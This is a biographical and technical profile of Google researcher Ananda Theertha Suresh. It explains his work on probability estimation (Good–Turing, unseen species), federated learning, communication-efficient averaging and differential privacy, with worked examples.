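# Ananda Theertha Suresh: from information theory at UC San Diego to Google Research

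## Who is Ananda Theertha Suresh, and how did the career run?

Ananda Theertha Suresh is a research scientist at Google Research in New York. He works, nearly always with co-authors, on problems that combine machine learning, statistics and information theory, the mathematics of storing data compactly and sending it reliably. His doctoral work at the University of California, San Diego, concerned how much a small sample can reveal about its source. At Google his subjects have included training models on data that stay on people's phones, protecting those people's privacy, and removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. In recent years he has also worked on making language models produce text faster and on the theory of aligning them, which means adjusting them so that their answers suit human preferences.

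### From Madras to San Diego

Suresh took a B.Tech. in engineering physics at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to a profile by the Marconi Society, which gives awards in communications engineering. The earliest paper in CSAuthors' bibliography of his work, which covers 2010 to 2025, is about the wiretap channel, an old problem in information theory. A sender wants to get a message to one receiver while an eavesdropper, who picks up only part of the signal, learns almost nothing.

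Suresh earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering under Alon Orlitsky, a professor with a second appointment in computer science. During this time, the titles of Suresh's papers move from communication towards statistics. One from 2012 is on closeness testing, which means deciding from samples whether two sources behave alike. Several from 2013 are on compressing data with very large alphabets (the alphabet is the set of symbols or words that can occur), and by 2015 the main theme is learning probabilities from samples. Compression and estimation are closely related, because a good compressor gives short codes to likely symbols, which requires estimating how likely each symbol is. The best-known result of the period, a 2015 paper with Orlitsky, explains why a wartime formula for the probability of things not yet seen works as well as it does.

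Suresh appears to have finished a doctorate at UC San Diego and joined Google between March 2016 and September 2017. Google's profile, Suresh's homepage and the Marconi Society's pages don't give the title or year of the thesis, or the year Suresh joined the company. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, the abstract of a talk in San Diego on 25 January 2016, Suresh (2016) still listed the university as an affiliation. Fox (2016), in *ECE Student, Professor Win Best Paper Award at NIPS Conference*, still described Suresh as a doctoral student on 1 March 2016. When the Marconi Society (2017) announced an award to Suresh on 12 September 2017, it described Suresh as a Google research scientist with a doctorate from San Diego.

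The move probably came early in that window. Suresh co-wrote a 2016 preprint on federated learning, a way of training a shared model while the raw data stay on users' devices, which Google researchers were developing at the time. The preprint is only weak evidence of an early move, since doctoral students often write such papers during internships. Suresh kept working with colleagues from San Diego. In *Jayadev Acharya*, Acharya mentions a tutorial that he, Orlitsky and Suresh gave at the 2016 IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory, and both men continued to write papers with Suresh.

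### At Google Research

Suresh has stayed at Google Research since. A UC San Diego report on a December 2017 machine learning conference placed him in Google's New York office. Google Research's page *Ananda Theertha Suresh* lists him as a research scientist. An undated speaker biography for a Yale event, also titled *Ananda Theertha Suresh*, lists him as a staff research scientist, the most senior title on any public page.

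CSAuthors lists at least 111 papers by Suresh, while the page *Suresh, Ananda Theertha* on ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 60. The larger figure overstates the number of separate works because it often counts a preprint and its published version as two papers. For example, SCAFFOLD, a method for federated learning, appears under both 2019 and 2020.

Suresh's papers from the first years at Google are mainly about federated learning and the amount of data that has to be sent. From 2018, a growing share deals with differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can change an algorithm's output distribution only slightly. A paper on machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data from a trained model, came out in 2021, followed by the first on speeding up language models in 2023 and several on alignment in 2024. Suresh also kept publishing on earlier subjects.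 The 2023 papers include work on estimating distributions from samples, the subject of the doctorate, and the 2025 papers include one on differential privacy and one on making a model forget a concept.

The fullest public account of Suresh's early work at Google is the Marconi Society's 2017 announcement, an award citation that is written to praise and describes the engineering in general terms. It concerns cheap phones on slow connections. For most machine learning features of the time, such as suggested search completions, the phone sent everything about the query to a server, and the server sent everything back. The Marconi Society identified the uplink, the path from phone to server, as the bottleneck. It credited Suresh's algorithms with cutting the data sent, and its cost to the user, by orders of magnitude, but gave no measurement or baseline. Like other award citations, the announcement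 also credits one person with shared work. Suresh wrote his 2017 paper on the subject, *Distributed mean estimation with limited communication*, with three co-authors.

Michael Riley, a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research, made the most concrete statement in the announcement. He said Suresh's research had led to better compression algorithms than Google had used before "for a given decompression time budget", and that millions of people were already using the work through speech and keyboard input in Google products. The time limit matters because smaller files usually take longer to unpack, and phones have limited storage and processing speed. Riley gave no figure for the saving either, but a manager's statement that a method is running in specific kinds of product is stronger evidence of practical use than the Society's general description.

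### Honours

Suresh was one of four people to receive the Marconi Society's Paul Baran Young Scholar Award in 2017. Academic advisors nominate the candidates, an international panel of engineers from universities and companies chooses the winners, and each winner receives $4,000 plus expenses for attending the ceremony. Orlitsky nominated Suresh and praised "crisp, insightful, and surprising results". The other two testimonials came from Riley and from Yihong Wu of Yale, a co-author, so everyone quoted in support knew the work firsthand.

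The paper prizes are a more independent measure, since conference committees award them competitively. The most prominent is the 2015 prize at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, which received more than 1,800 submissions that year, according to Fox. The source for the 2020 and 2021 awards is Suresh's homepage, *Ananda Theertha Suresh*, which marks both papers as winners. Conference records confirm the papers and their authors. The 2020 paper, by Acharya and Suresh, is the first in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 31st International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory* and is about how closely someone can fit a test set just by submitting answers and seeing the scores. The 2021 paper, *On the Rényi Differential Privacy of the Shuffle Model*, by Girgis, Data and colleagues, is about the privacy people gain when a system mixes their reports together before anyone analyses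 them.

| Year | Honour | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best paper, communications track, IEEE NCC (an Indian communications conference) | – | – |
| 2015 | Best paper, NIPS | *Competitive distribution estimation* | Orlitsky |
| 2017 | Best paper, honourable mention, ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | *A unified maximum likelihood approach for optimal distribution property estimation* | Acharya, Das, Orlitsky |
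| 2017 | Paul Baran Young Scholar Award, Marconi Society | Research at San Diego and Google | Individual award |
| 2020 | Best paper, ALT (Algorithmic Learning Theory) | *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* | Acharya |
| 2021 | Best paper, CCS (the ACM's computer security conference) | *On the Rényi Differential Privacy of the Shuffle Model* | Girgis, Data, Diggavi, Kairouz |

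According to the Marconi Society, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also picked Suresh's work for its first "best of theory" session in 2017.

### Stated aims

Suresh's stated aims have been fairly steady, apart from the addition of privacy. In 2017, the Marconi Society reported that Suresh's goal was to understand the fundamental limits of what is possible in data science and use that understanding to build tools for people with limited resources. Suresh's homepage describes current research as algorithms and theory for "resource and privacy considerations" in practical machine learning systems, and lists federated learning, unlearning, privacy and language models as topics. "Resource" here includes the number of samples someone has, the bits a phone must send, the memory on the device and the time a model takes to produce an answer.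 One paper on Google Research's page reports training speech recognition models on users' own devices with 60 per cent of the memory needed by the full-precision model, at comparable accuracy.

Suresh also writes of being "a theoretician by training", and many of the results reflect this. A typical theorem in this field establishes a guarantee for a method and shows that no other method could do much better. Suresh appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or AI governance, and the technical papers don't provide a basis for inferring a view on either.

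### Distributions, samples and language models

A *distribution* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. The set of outcomes is called the *alphabet*, and its size is k, which is 2 for a coin and 6 for a die. If the outcomes are the words of a language or the species in a forest, k may be many thousands, and often nobody knows it exactly.

A *sample* is one outcome drawn at random according to those probabilities. In practice, people rarely see the distribution itself and have to infer it from n samples, which can be misleading. A fair coin, for example, gives seven or more heads in ten flips about 17 per cent of the time. An *estimator* is a rule for estimating the probabilities from the samples. The obvious one uses the observed fraction, so after seven heads in ten flips it puts the probability of heads at 0.7.

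A language model is a distribution too, though over a much bigger alphabet. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and then a probability of 0.8 to stopping there, the one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. All other answers, including longer ones that begin with "Paris", share the remaining 0.28. Each reply is one sample from this distribution, so the same question can get different replies.

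Nobody could write such a distribution out in full, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens. But a researcher can draw samples from it and compute the probability of any particular answer by the multiplication above. Treating a model as a distribution also makes some claims precise. For example, the speed-up methods Suresh has worked on are guaranteed to leave the distribution of the large model's output exactly unchanged, which is a much stronger guarantee than answers of similar quality.

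The remaining tool is a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) of a distribution q from a distribution p is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is easiest to think of p as the truth and q as somebody's model of it. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the modelled one, then average those logarithms using the true probabilities as weights.

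For a fair coin and a model that gives heads 3/4 and tails 1/4, heads contributes ½ × ln(0.5/0.75), or about −0.203, and tails contributes ½ × ln(0.5/0.25), or about 0.347. The total is 0.144 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A single term can be negative, as it is for heads, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

In compression, the KL divergence measures the extra storage needed per flip when a code is designed for the wrong probabilities. The best code for a long run of fair coin flips needs 1 bit per flip. A code designed for the lopsided coin needs about 1.21 bits per flip on the same data, and the extra 0.21 is the KL divergence converted from nats to bits.

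KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the true coin is the lopsided one and the model is fair, the divergence is 0.131 nats. Alignment research generally puts the altered model first and the original second. If a model once gave two answers equal probability and now gives one of them 3/4, its divergence from the original is also 0.131 nats.

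KL divergence also reaches its worst value, infinity, if q gives probability zero to something that can happen, because the ratio inside the logarithm then has a zero denominator. For example, three flips of a fair coin come up all heads one time in eight. Someone who then uses the observed fractions as probabilities will give tails a probability of zero, making the divergence infinite.

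## What did the doctoral work show about estimating probabilities from few samples?

When an alphabet is large, most outcomes never appear in the sample. A common phrase may occur a few hundred times in a body of text, while tens of thousands of words could follow it. Using the observed fractions as estimates would give all the missing words a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A usable estimator therefore has to reserve some probability for symbols that are not in the sample. Much of Suresh's work at San Diego was about how much to reserve and how to prove that the choice is good.

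### Designing for the worst case

The oldest remedy is to add a constant to every count. An *add-constant estimator* gives a symbol that appeared t times a probability proportional to t + β, for some fixed β. Laplace's version adds 1, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov version, common in data compression, adds 1/2. After one head and two tails, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate for heads is 1.5/4, or 3/8.

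Add-constant estimators are nearly optimal by the usual theoretical standard, *min-max loss*, which is the smallest worst-case expected KL divergence that any estimator can achieve across all distributions. When the sample size n is much larger than the alphabet size k, this loss is about (k − 1)/2n, and adding roughly 3/4 to each count achieves it. When k is much larger than n, it is about log(k/n), and add-constant estimators achieve that too.

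The distributions behind these worst cases are close to uniform, but words, surnames and species usually follow something like a power law, with a few common items and many rare ones. In *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, Orlitsky and Suresh (2015) give an extreme example of an easy distribution, a source that always produces the same symbol. Assigning probability 1 to the first symbol that appears gives zero loss. If the alphabet has 10,000 symbols and 1,000 draws all produce the same one, adding 1 to every count gives that symbol a probability of 1,001/11,000, about 9 per cent, and spreads the other 91 per cent over symbols that never occur. The resulting loss is about 2.4 nats.

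Suresh explained the problem to Fox by comparing it to buying a vehicle. Someone who wants the best worst-case time over snow, desert and road will end up with a tank, which is a poor choice for the roads where most people drive. Suresh said Good–Turing is more like a Transformer, which adapts to its surroundings. The tank analogy came from an anonymous NIPS reviewer of *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, who wrote that a tank is the fastest vehicle in the min-max sense because it beats everything else in deep mud. The authors asked permission to reuse the analogy.

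### The Good–Turing formula

I. J. Good published the formula in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Write φₜ for the number of symbols that appear exactly t times in the sample. A symbol x that appeared t times then gets the probability

q(x) = (t + 1)/n × φₜ₊₁/φₜ.

The estimate for one symbol depends on how many other symbols appeared the same number of times and how many appeared exactly one more time.

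The sample a, b, c, a, b, d, e shows where this comes from. If we set aside each of the seven draws in turn and look for its symbol among the other six, three draws (c, d and e) have no match, which suggests that a new draw has a 3/7 chance of being an unseen symbol. Four draws (both a's and both b's) have exactly one match, so the symbols seen once share a probability of 4/7, or 4/21 each for c, d and e. No draw has two matches, so a and b, which were seen twice, get a probability of zero.

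That last result is absurd, since a and b are the most frequent symbols in the sample. Practitioners have long avoided it by keeping the formula for rare symbols and using observed fractions for common ones. In their experiments, Orlitsky and Suresh used this rule:

- if t is greater than φₜ₊₁, q(x) = t/N;
- otherwise, q(x) = (t + 1)/N × (φₜ₊₁ + 1)/φₜ.

The extra 1 keeps every probability above zero, and dividing by N makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, before the division, the unseen symbols get 4 between them, and c, d and e get 2 each. Since no symbol appeared three times, a and b keep their observed counts of 2. These values add up to 14, so N is 14, the unseen symbols share a probability of 2/7, and each of the five seen symbols gets 1/7. The estimate is still crude, because a symbol seen twice gets no more than a symbol seen once.

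People working on language models adopted Good–Turing quickly, but for half a century nobody proved anything about its performance. Starting in 2000, several papers showed that variants of it accurately estimate the combined probability of all symbols that appear a given number of times, however large the alphabet. Those results did not settle how well it estimates the probability of each individual word, which a speech recogniser needs.

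### Two well-informed rivals

Orlitsky and Suresh responded by changing the standard of comparison. They used *competitive regret*, which is an estimator's extra loss compared with a rival estimator that is given facts about the true distribution. If the rival is given the whole distribution, it has no loss, so the regret is just ordinary loss and the worst case is still hopeless. Matching a rival that is given nothing would show little. Orlitsky and Suresh therefore chose two rivals that are given a great deal of information but can still be matched.

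The *label-blind rival* knows the list of probabilities but not which symbol each one belongs to. If the list is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it still has to use the sample to work out which symbol has probability 0.5.

The *natural rival* is an estimator that is given the exact distribution but must assign the same probability to symbols that appeared equally often. If a and b have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and each appeared twice, the natural rival must assign 0.2 to both. The restriction is reasonable because the sample alone gives no reason to treat a and b differently.

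A simple Good–Turing variant that uses observed fractions for common symbols has a regret of at most (3 + o(1))/n^(1/3) against either rival, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. A more complex variant, which the two had proposed in 2013 with Jayadev Acharya and Ashkan Jafarpour, has a regret of min(k/n, 1/√n), up to logarithmic factors. The k/n term applies only when the alphabet has fewer than √n symbols.

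Neither guarantee gets worse as the alphabet grows. With a million samples and an alphabet of 100 million, the min-max loss is about ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The complex variant comes within about 0.001 nats of both estimators it is compared with, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

An estimator with small regret can still have a large loss, because the rivals it is compared with sometimes do badly. Suppose only one symbol in a hundred can occur, those symbols are equally likely, and the sample contains only a small share of them. The label-blind rival is given this information but can't tell which of the unseen symbols are possible, so it loses about 4.6 nats. A good estimator will lose about as much. If every symbol in the alphabet is equally likely, the list of probabilities determines the whole distribution, so the label-blind rival loses nothing and the estimator's loss is tiny. The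 authors told a referee that they expected more structured distributions to be easier but could not yet formalise or prove this.

### Why the proof works

The first step is to show that the natural rival is at least as strong as the label-blind one. The label-blind rival has no information about which symbol is which, so its best strategy is to average over every possible relabelling of the alphabet, giving more weight to those that make the observed sample likely. Swapping two symbols that appeared equally often doesn't change this average, so they get the same probability. The label-blind rival's best estimator therefore follows the natural rival's rule, but the natural rival has more information, so any regret bound against the natural rival also holds against the label-blind one.

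The second step makes the problem much smaller. The natural rival and a Good–Turing estimator both divide probability equally among symbols with the same count, so they can differ only in the total they give each group. Let Sₜ be the true total probability of the symbols that appeared t times, and Ŝₜ the estimate of it. The regret is then the expected value of

Σ Sₜ log( Sₜ / Ŝₜ ),

which is a KL divergence between two short lists. In the seven-letter example there are only three totals to estimate, for counts of zero, one and two. A sample of a million can't contain more than about 1,400 different positive counts, whatever the size of the alphabet, because 1 + 2 + 3 + … soon exceeds a million. These group totals are just what the earlier work on Good–Turing had shown how to estimate, and the 2013 algorithm supplies the 1/√n.

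The same idea explains a later refinement, an estimator that Yi Hao and Orlitsky designed in 2019. Its excess loss is roughly the number of different counts in the sample divided by the sample size n, which is never much more than 1/√n and is often far less. A lower bound in *Profile Entropy* (2020) shows that this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

### The simulations

Orlitsky and Suresh tested the modified formula on six kinds of distribution over 10,000 symbols: a uniform one, a step (half the symbols three times as likely as the other half), two power laws, and two drawn at random from standard families. Sample sizes ran from 1,000 to 50,000, and they averaged the results over 200 trials. They compared the formula with three add-constant estimators and with the natural rival, which they could include because they knew the true distribution in the simulation.

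The modified formula came close to the natural rival on all six distributions. It clearly beat the add-constant estimators on the uniform, step and power-law distributions. On the two random families, which suit add-constant estimators by design, all the methods did about equally well. The test supports the claim that one method can adapt to very different sources, but all the data were synthetic and the alphabet size never changed.

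### A better method in 2025

The 2015 paper proved that no estimator can have a regret much below min(k/n, 1/√n) against the natural rival, so its complex variant was already nearly optimal by that measure. Against the label-blind rival, the paper ruled out only a regret below about min(k/n, 1/n^(2/3)), and nobody knew whether another method could reach that bound.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, proved that one can. The team included Yihong Wu, Suresh's co-author on unseen species. Their method begins by pretending that nature drew each symbol's expected count from some unknown distribution G. It finds the G that makes the observed counts most likely, then estimates each symbol's expected count given how often it appeared. For a symbol seen t times, that estimate is

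(t + 1) × f(t + 1)/f(t),

where f(t) is the probability that G implies for a count of t. This is the Good–Turing formula with the raw numbers φₜ replaced by smooth, fitted ones. The fitting removes the zeros and the need for a threshold, and it guarantees that a symbol seen more often never gets a lower probability.

Han and colleagues couldn't reuse the 2015 proof, because every estimator has a regret of at least about 1/√n against the natural rival. Instead, they compared their method with a weaker rival that estimates each symbol's probability from that symbol's count alone, and showed that this rival is almost as good as the label-blind one. They also proved that Good–Turing with any fixed threshold can't reach the optimal rate once the alphabet has at least √n symbols.

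| Regret against the label-blind rival, large alphabet | Rate | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Good–Turing variant, upper bound (Orlitsky and Suresh) | 3/n^(1/3) | 0.03 |
| Complex Good–Turing variant, upper bound (Orlitsky and Suresh) | 1/n^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Good–Turing with any fixed threshold, lower bound (Han and colleagues) | 1/n^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Maximum likelihood, upper bound (Han and colleagues) | 1/n^(2/3) | 0.0001 |
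| Any estimator, lower bound (Orlitsky and Suresh) | 1/n^(2/3) | 0.0001 |

The figures leave out logarithmic factors and, except in the top row, constants. The omission is large for the 2025 theorem, whose bound includes the fourteenth power of log(nk). With a million samples and 10,000 symbols, this factor is about 10¹⁹, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that size. The theorem describes how fast the regret eventually falls, and the case for using the method in practice rests on the experiments.

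The experiments are fairly convincing. Han and colleagues estimated word frequencies from parts of *Hamlet* (4,804 distinct words) and *The Fellowship of the Ring* (10,552), using both random samples and consecutive passages. Their method outperformed modified Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes. It also did better on US census data covering 1,446 racial and ethnic groups and 162,254 surnames. On synthetic power-law data, Good–Turing did better with small samples but worse with larger ones.

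In another test, Han and colleagues fitted G to the whole of *Hamlet* and used it to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's other plays from a fifth of each text. This beat modified Good–Turing on 32 of 38 plays. The same G didn't work well on Tolkien, so it probably reflected something specific to Shakespeare's vocabulary.

### Predicting unseen species

A related question is how many new symbols a further sample will contain. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and George Toulmin later gave a formula for a further sample r times as large as the original one:

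φ₁r − φ₂r² + φ₃r³ − φ₄r⁴ + …

For Corbet's return trip, r is 1, and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. It works well up to r = 1 but breaks down beyond that because the powers of r grow so quickly. For four more years of trapping (r = 2), Corbet's table, which stops at species caught 15 times, gives 8,388 new species. Dropping the table's last entry changes the answer to −188,220.

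Suresh, Orlitsky and Wu fixed this in a 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by averaging over randomly chosen cut-offs for the sum. A single fixed cut-off doesn't work because the last remaining term can dominate, but the error tends to switch between too high and too low as the cut-off moves, so averaging lets the errors cancel. This amounts to multiplying each term by a weight that shrinks as the power of r grows. One choice of weights reproduces a method that people had used for decades without any guarantee, which Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted introduced in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

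The main result is that prediction is possible for r up to a constant multiple of log n, and no method can extend that range by more than a constant factor. Accuracy falls well before the limit. The paper's best bound on the mean squared error, divided by the square of the largest possible number of new species, is about 0.00016 at r = 2 and 0.10 at r = 10 for a million samples, ignoring constants. Always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25 on the same scale. In tests on *Hamlet*, skin bacteria and census surnames, the new method beat the estimators ecologists were using. For *Hamlet* and the skin bacteria, a fifth of the data was enough for a good estimate.

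Later work refined these results. Hao and Li (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, found that the limit for predicting how many symbols will appear at least μ times is about (log n)/μ. Yury Polyanskiy and Wu, in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), showed that the best possible error for a fixed r falls as n^(−2/(r+1)), up to logarithmic factors. At r = 10, this rate lowers the 0.10 only to about 0.08.

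Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, objects that Polyanskiy and Wu's estimator has constants too large for its guarantee to be meaningful at realistic sample sizes. The estimator also needs the order in which the species appeared, which Corbet's table doesn't record. Eriksson's estimator needs only the counts and has better worst-case guarantees than either earlier method for r between 1 and about log n.

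### One method for many properties

Sometimes people need only a number that summarises a distribution, such as how many symbols are possible or how unpredictable the next one is (the *entropy*). By 2016, researchers had nearly optimal methods for estimating several such numbers, but each used its own elaborate technique. *A Unified Maximum Likelihood Approach for Optimal Distribution Property Estimation* (Acharya, Das, Orlitsky and Suresh, 2016), a preprint of their ICML 2017 paper, showed that a single method could replace them.

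The method, *profile maximum likelihood*, dates from work by Orlitsky and others in 2004. It uses only the pattern of counts, called the profile, and ignores which symbol is which. For the sample a, b, a, c, the profile is one symbol seen twice and two seen once. A source whose probabilities match the observed fractions, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, produces this profile 37.5 per cent of the time. Five equally likely symbols produce it 57.6 per cent of the time, more than any other distribution does. The method therefore selects that distribution, which includes two symbols that never appeared in the sample. The entropy estimate is the entropy of these five equal probabilities.

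Acharya and colleagues proved that this is optimal, up to constant factors in the number of samples, for estimating entropy, the number of possible symbols, the number of distinct symbols expected in a larger sample, and the distance from a uniform distribution. For entropy, the number of samples needed grows as k/log k, whereas using the observed fractions requires a number proportional to k.

The core of the proof compares profile maximum likelihood with a specialised method that uses only the profile and, whatever the true distribution, gets within ε of the right answer except with probability δ. If a profile has a probability above δ under the true distribution, the specialised method's answer for that profile must be within ε. The maximum likelihood distribution makes the profile at least as probable, so the same answer must be within ε for that distribution too. The property's true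 values for the two distributions are therefore within 2ε of each other. This means profile maximum likelihood can be off by more than 2ε only on profiles with probability δ or less. A sample of size n has at most e^(3√n) possible profiles, so the probability of such an error is at most δe^(3√n). For the four properties, Acharya and colleagues showed that δ can be made to shrink almost exponentially in n, fast enough to outweigh the e^(3√n) factor.

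The drawback is that finding the most likely distribution for a profile is computationally hard. The guarantees still hold for a rough approximation, which allows faster algorithms. Han and colleagues' 2025 method is closely related, since it solves an easier, relaxed version of the same optimisation problem. They also showed that profile maximum likelihood comes close to the optimal regret for estimating the whole distribution.

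## How can a model learn from private data, and forget it?

In his doctoral work, Suresh assumed that someone could look at all the samples. A phone keyboard learns best from what its users type, but those samples are private messages spread over millions of devices.

### One round of federated learning

Federated learning avoids collecting the messages, because only changes to the model leave each device. The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

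1. The server picks some of the available devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device takes several training steps on its own data.
3. Each device uploads the difference between its new model and the one it received.
4. The server averages these differences and adds the result to the shared model.

Keyboard models have to be small in any case, because a key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds, according to *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019). Even so, the upload in step 3 is often the bottleneck. The server can broadcast one model to all the devices, but each one has to send back a different update. An update of 21 million numbers takes 84 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per number.

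### Sending fewer bits

In *Distributed Mean Estimation with Limited Communication*, Suresh, Yu and colleagues (2016) asked how accurately a server can average n vectors of d numbers each, one from each device, if every device sends only a few bits per number. Their simplest scheme is random rounding. Suppose 1,000 devices each hold 0.3, and everyone knows the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Each device sends 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, whereas with ordinary rounding every device would send 0. The average of the randomly rounded numbers is unbiased, meaning its expected value is 0.3, and its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 0.0145.

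To send a vector, each device uses the vector's smallest and largest numbers as the two levels, and sends those as well. The error is the expected squared distance between the estimated average and the true one. With n devices and d numbers per vector, it can be about d/(2n) times the average squared length of the vectors. For 1,000 devices and a million numbers per vector, that is 500 times the average squared length, so the estimate would be almost entirely noise.

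Rounding gets less accurate as the gap between the largest and smallest numbers grows, so a few extreme values make it coarse for all the others. *Random rotation* reduces the gap by spreading extreme values over the whole vector. All the devices apply the same random rotation before rounding, and the server reverses it after averaging. For example, the rotation turns (−1, 1, 0, 0) into a vector with only two different values, so one bit per number describes it exactly.

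*Variable-length coding* leaves the vector unchanged and rounds each number to one of about √d levels, or roughly 1,000 for a million numbers. Sending a level would normally take 10 bits. But only a few numbers in a vector can be large compared with its total length, so most of them fall into a handful of levels near zero. Giving those levels short codes reduces the average to about 2.8 bits per number.

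| Scheme | Error bound, times average squared length | Bits per number | Bound for d = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | d/2n | 1 | 500 |
| Random rotation, then rounding | (2 ln d + 2)/n | 1 | 0.03 |
| Variable-length coding | 1/2n | about 2.8 | 0.0005 |

The gap between the last two schemes is smaller if rotation uses 3 bits per number, because it can then use eight levels, and its bound falls to 0.0006. Rotation's messages also have a fixed length, so they work with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the total.

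Suresh and colleagues also proved that coding, combined with letting only a random share of the devices transmit, is the best possible up to a constant factor. If the devices send c bits in total, the smallest worst-case error is about d/c, so halving the upload doubles the error. The researchers tested the methods on two image datasets, with 10 devices for clustering and 100 for finding a principal direction, but did not train a neural network in either test. Coding had the lowest error in most settings, while rotation was competitive at low bit rates.

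The optimality proof assumes that each device transmits independently. *Correlated Quantization for Distributed Mean Estimation and Optimization* (Suresh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead uses shared randomness to spread the devices' rounding thresholds evenly. If the 1,000 devices holding 0.3 used such thresholds, exactly 300 would send 1, and the average would have no rounding error.

### When devices hold different data

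Taking several training steps between uploads also saves communication, but it causes a problem called *client drift* when people's data differ. Suppose the model is a single number x, device A's loss is x² and device B's is 9(x − 10)². The total loss is lowest at x = 9. But if each device trains until it reaches its own minimum, A returns 0 and B returns 10, and the server's average is 5.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, a paper with Suresh among its six authors, proved that drift slows federated averaging even when every device takes part and there is no sampling noise. After R rounds, the error can still be proportional to G²/R², where G measures how much the devices' gradients differ. (A gradient gives the direction and steepness of the loss, and training moves against it.)

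SCAFFOLD corrects each local step. Device i keeps an estimate cᵢ of the gradient on its own data, and the server keeps the average c of these estimates. Instead of its own gradient gᵢ, the device uses

gᵢ − cᵢ + c.

At x = 9, A's gradient is 18 and B's is −18, so c is 0. Once the devices have learned these values, A uses 2x − 18 and B uses 18(x − 10) + 18. Both are zero at x = 9, so both devices stay there however many local steps they take.

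The number of rounds SCAFFOLD needs does not depend on G. A later analysis, *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), also showed that adding devices reduces the work proportionately (a linear speed-up). But each device has to store cᵢ until it next takes part, and upload a correction as large as the model update, which doubles the traffic. The bound on the number of rounds also grows with the ratio of all devices to those used in each round, a serious drawback when there are millions of phones.

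### Results with keyboards and larger models

Averaging can also produce a model that works well for most people and badly for a minority. In 2019 Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Suresh proposed *agnostic* federated learning, which trains for the mixture of user groups on which the model does worst. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) adapted this to large numbers of phones and tested it live on a Spanish keyboard. The groups were users in the United States, in Argentina and in some other Latin American countries. Training ran for 3,000 rounds with 500 phones in each, and in total about 1.5 million phones processed about 141 million sentences.

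Under ordinary averaging, Argentina had the worst *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. Training only on Argentine phones improved the result there but made it much worse elsewhere. The agnostic method also improved the result for Argentina, and it harmed the other groups less than Argentine-only training did.

These figures also show why SCAFFOLD is poorly suited to phones. Since 500 × 3,000 is 1.5 million, the average phone took part about once, so it would rarely have reused a stored correction.

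*Scaling Language Model Size in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (2022), which Suresh co-authored with Ro and Breiner, describes training a 21-million-parameter Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It matched the perplexity of a similarly sized LSTM (an older architecture) with about a tenth of the upload, and its perplexity was 11 per cent lower than that of the smaller LSTMs in common use. They reduced the upload by training only part of the model, rounding the updates, starting from a pretrained model and using optimisers that need less communication. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but the comparison shows that the upload need not grow in proportion to model size.

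Phones usually train models with a basic optimiser because better ones need more memory. In *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), Ro, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, including Suresh, changed the model to suit the optimiser. Their modified recurrent network learned faster and performed better than the standard one in large-scale experiments, including live training on millions of keyboards.

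### Differential privacy and shuffling

Keeping raw data on the phone gives only basic privacy, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer. Take two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's data. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set W of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ W] + δ.

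With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent.

If people don't trust the server, they can randomise their own answers before sending them. For a yes/no question, telling the truth 62 per cent of the time gives each person a privacy guarantee of ε₀ = 0.5, but this much noise makes the results less accurate. In the *shuffle model*, a secure intermediary also mixes all the answers, so the server can't tell who sent which. This strengthens the guarantee without adding noise.

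Training takes many rounds, and each one leaks a little more information about the private data. The prize-winning 2021 paper by Girgis and colleagues tracks this leakage with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence whose bounds add up across rounds. It proves the first non-trivial guarantee of this kind for any method of randomising answers from a discrete set.

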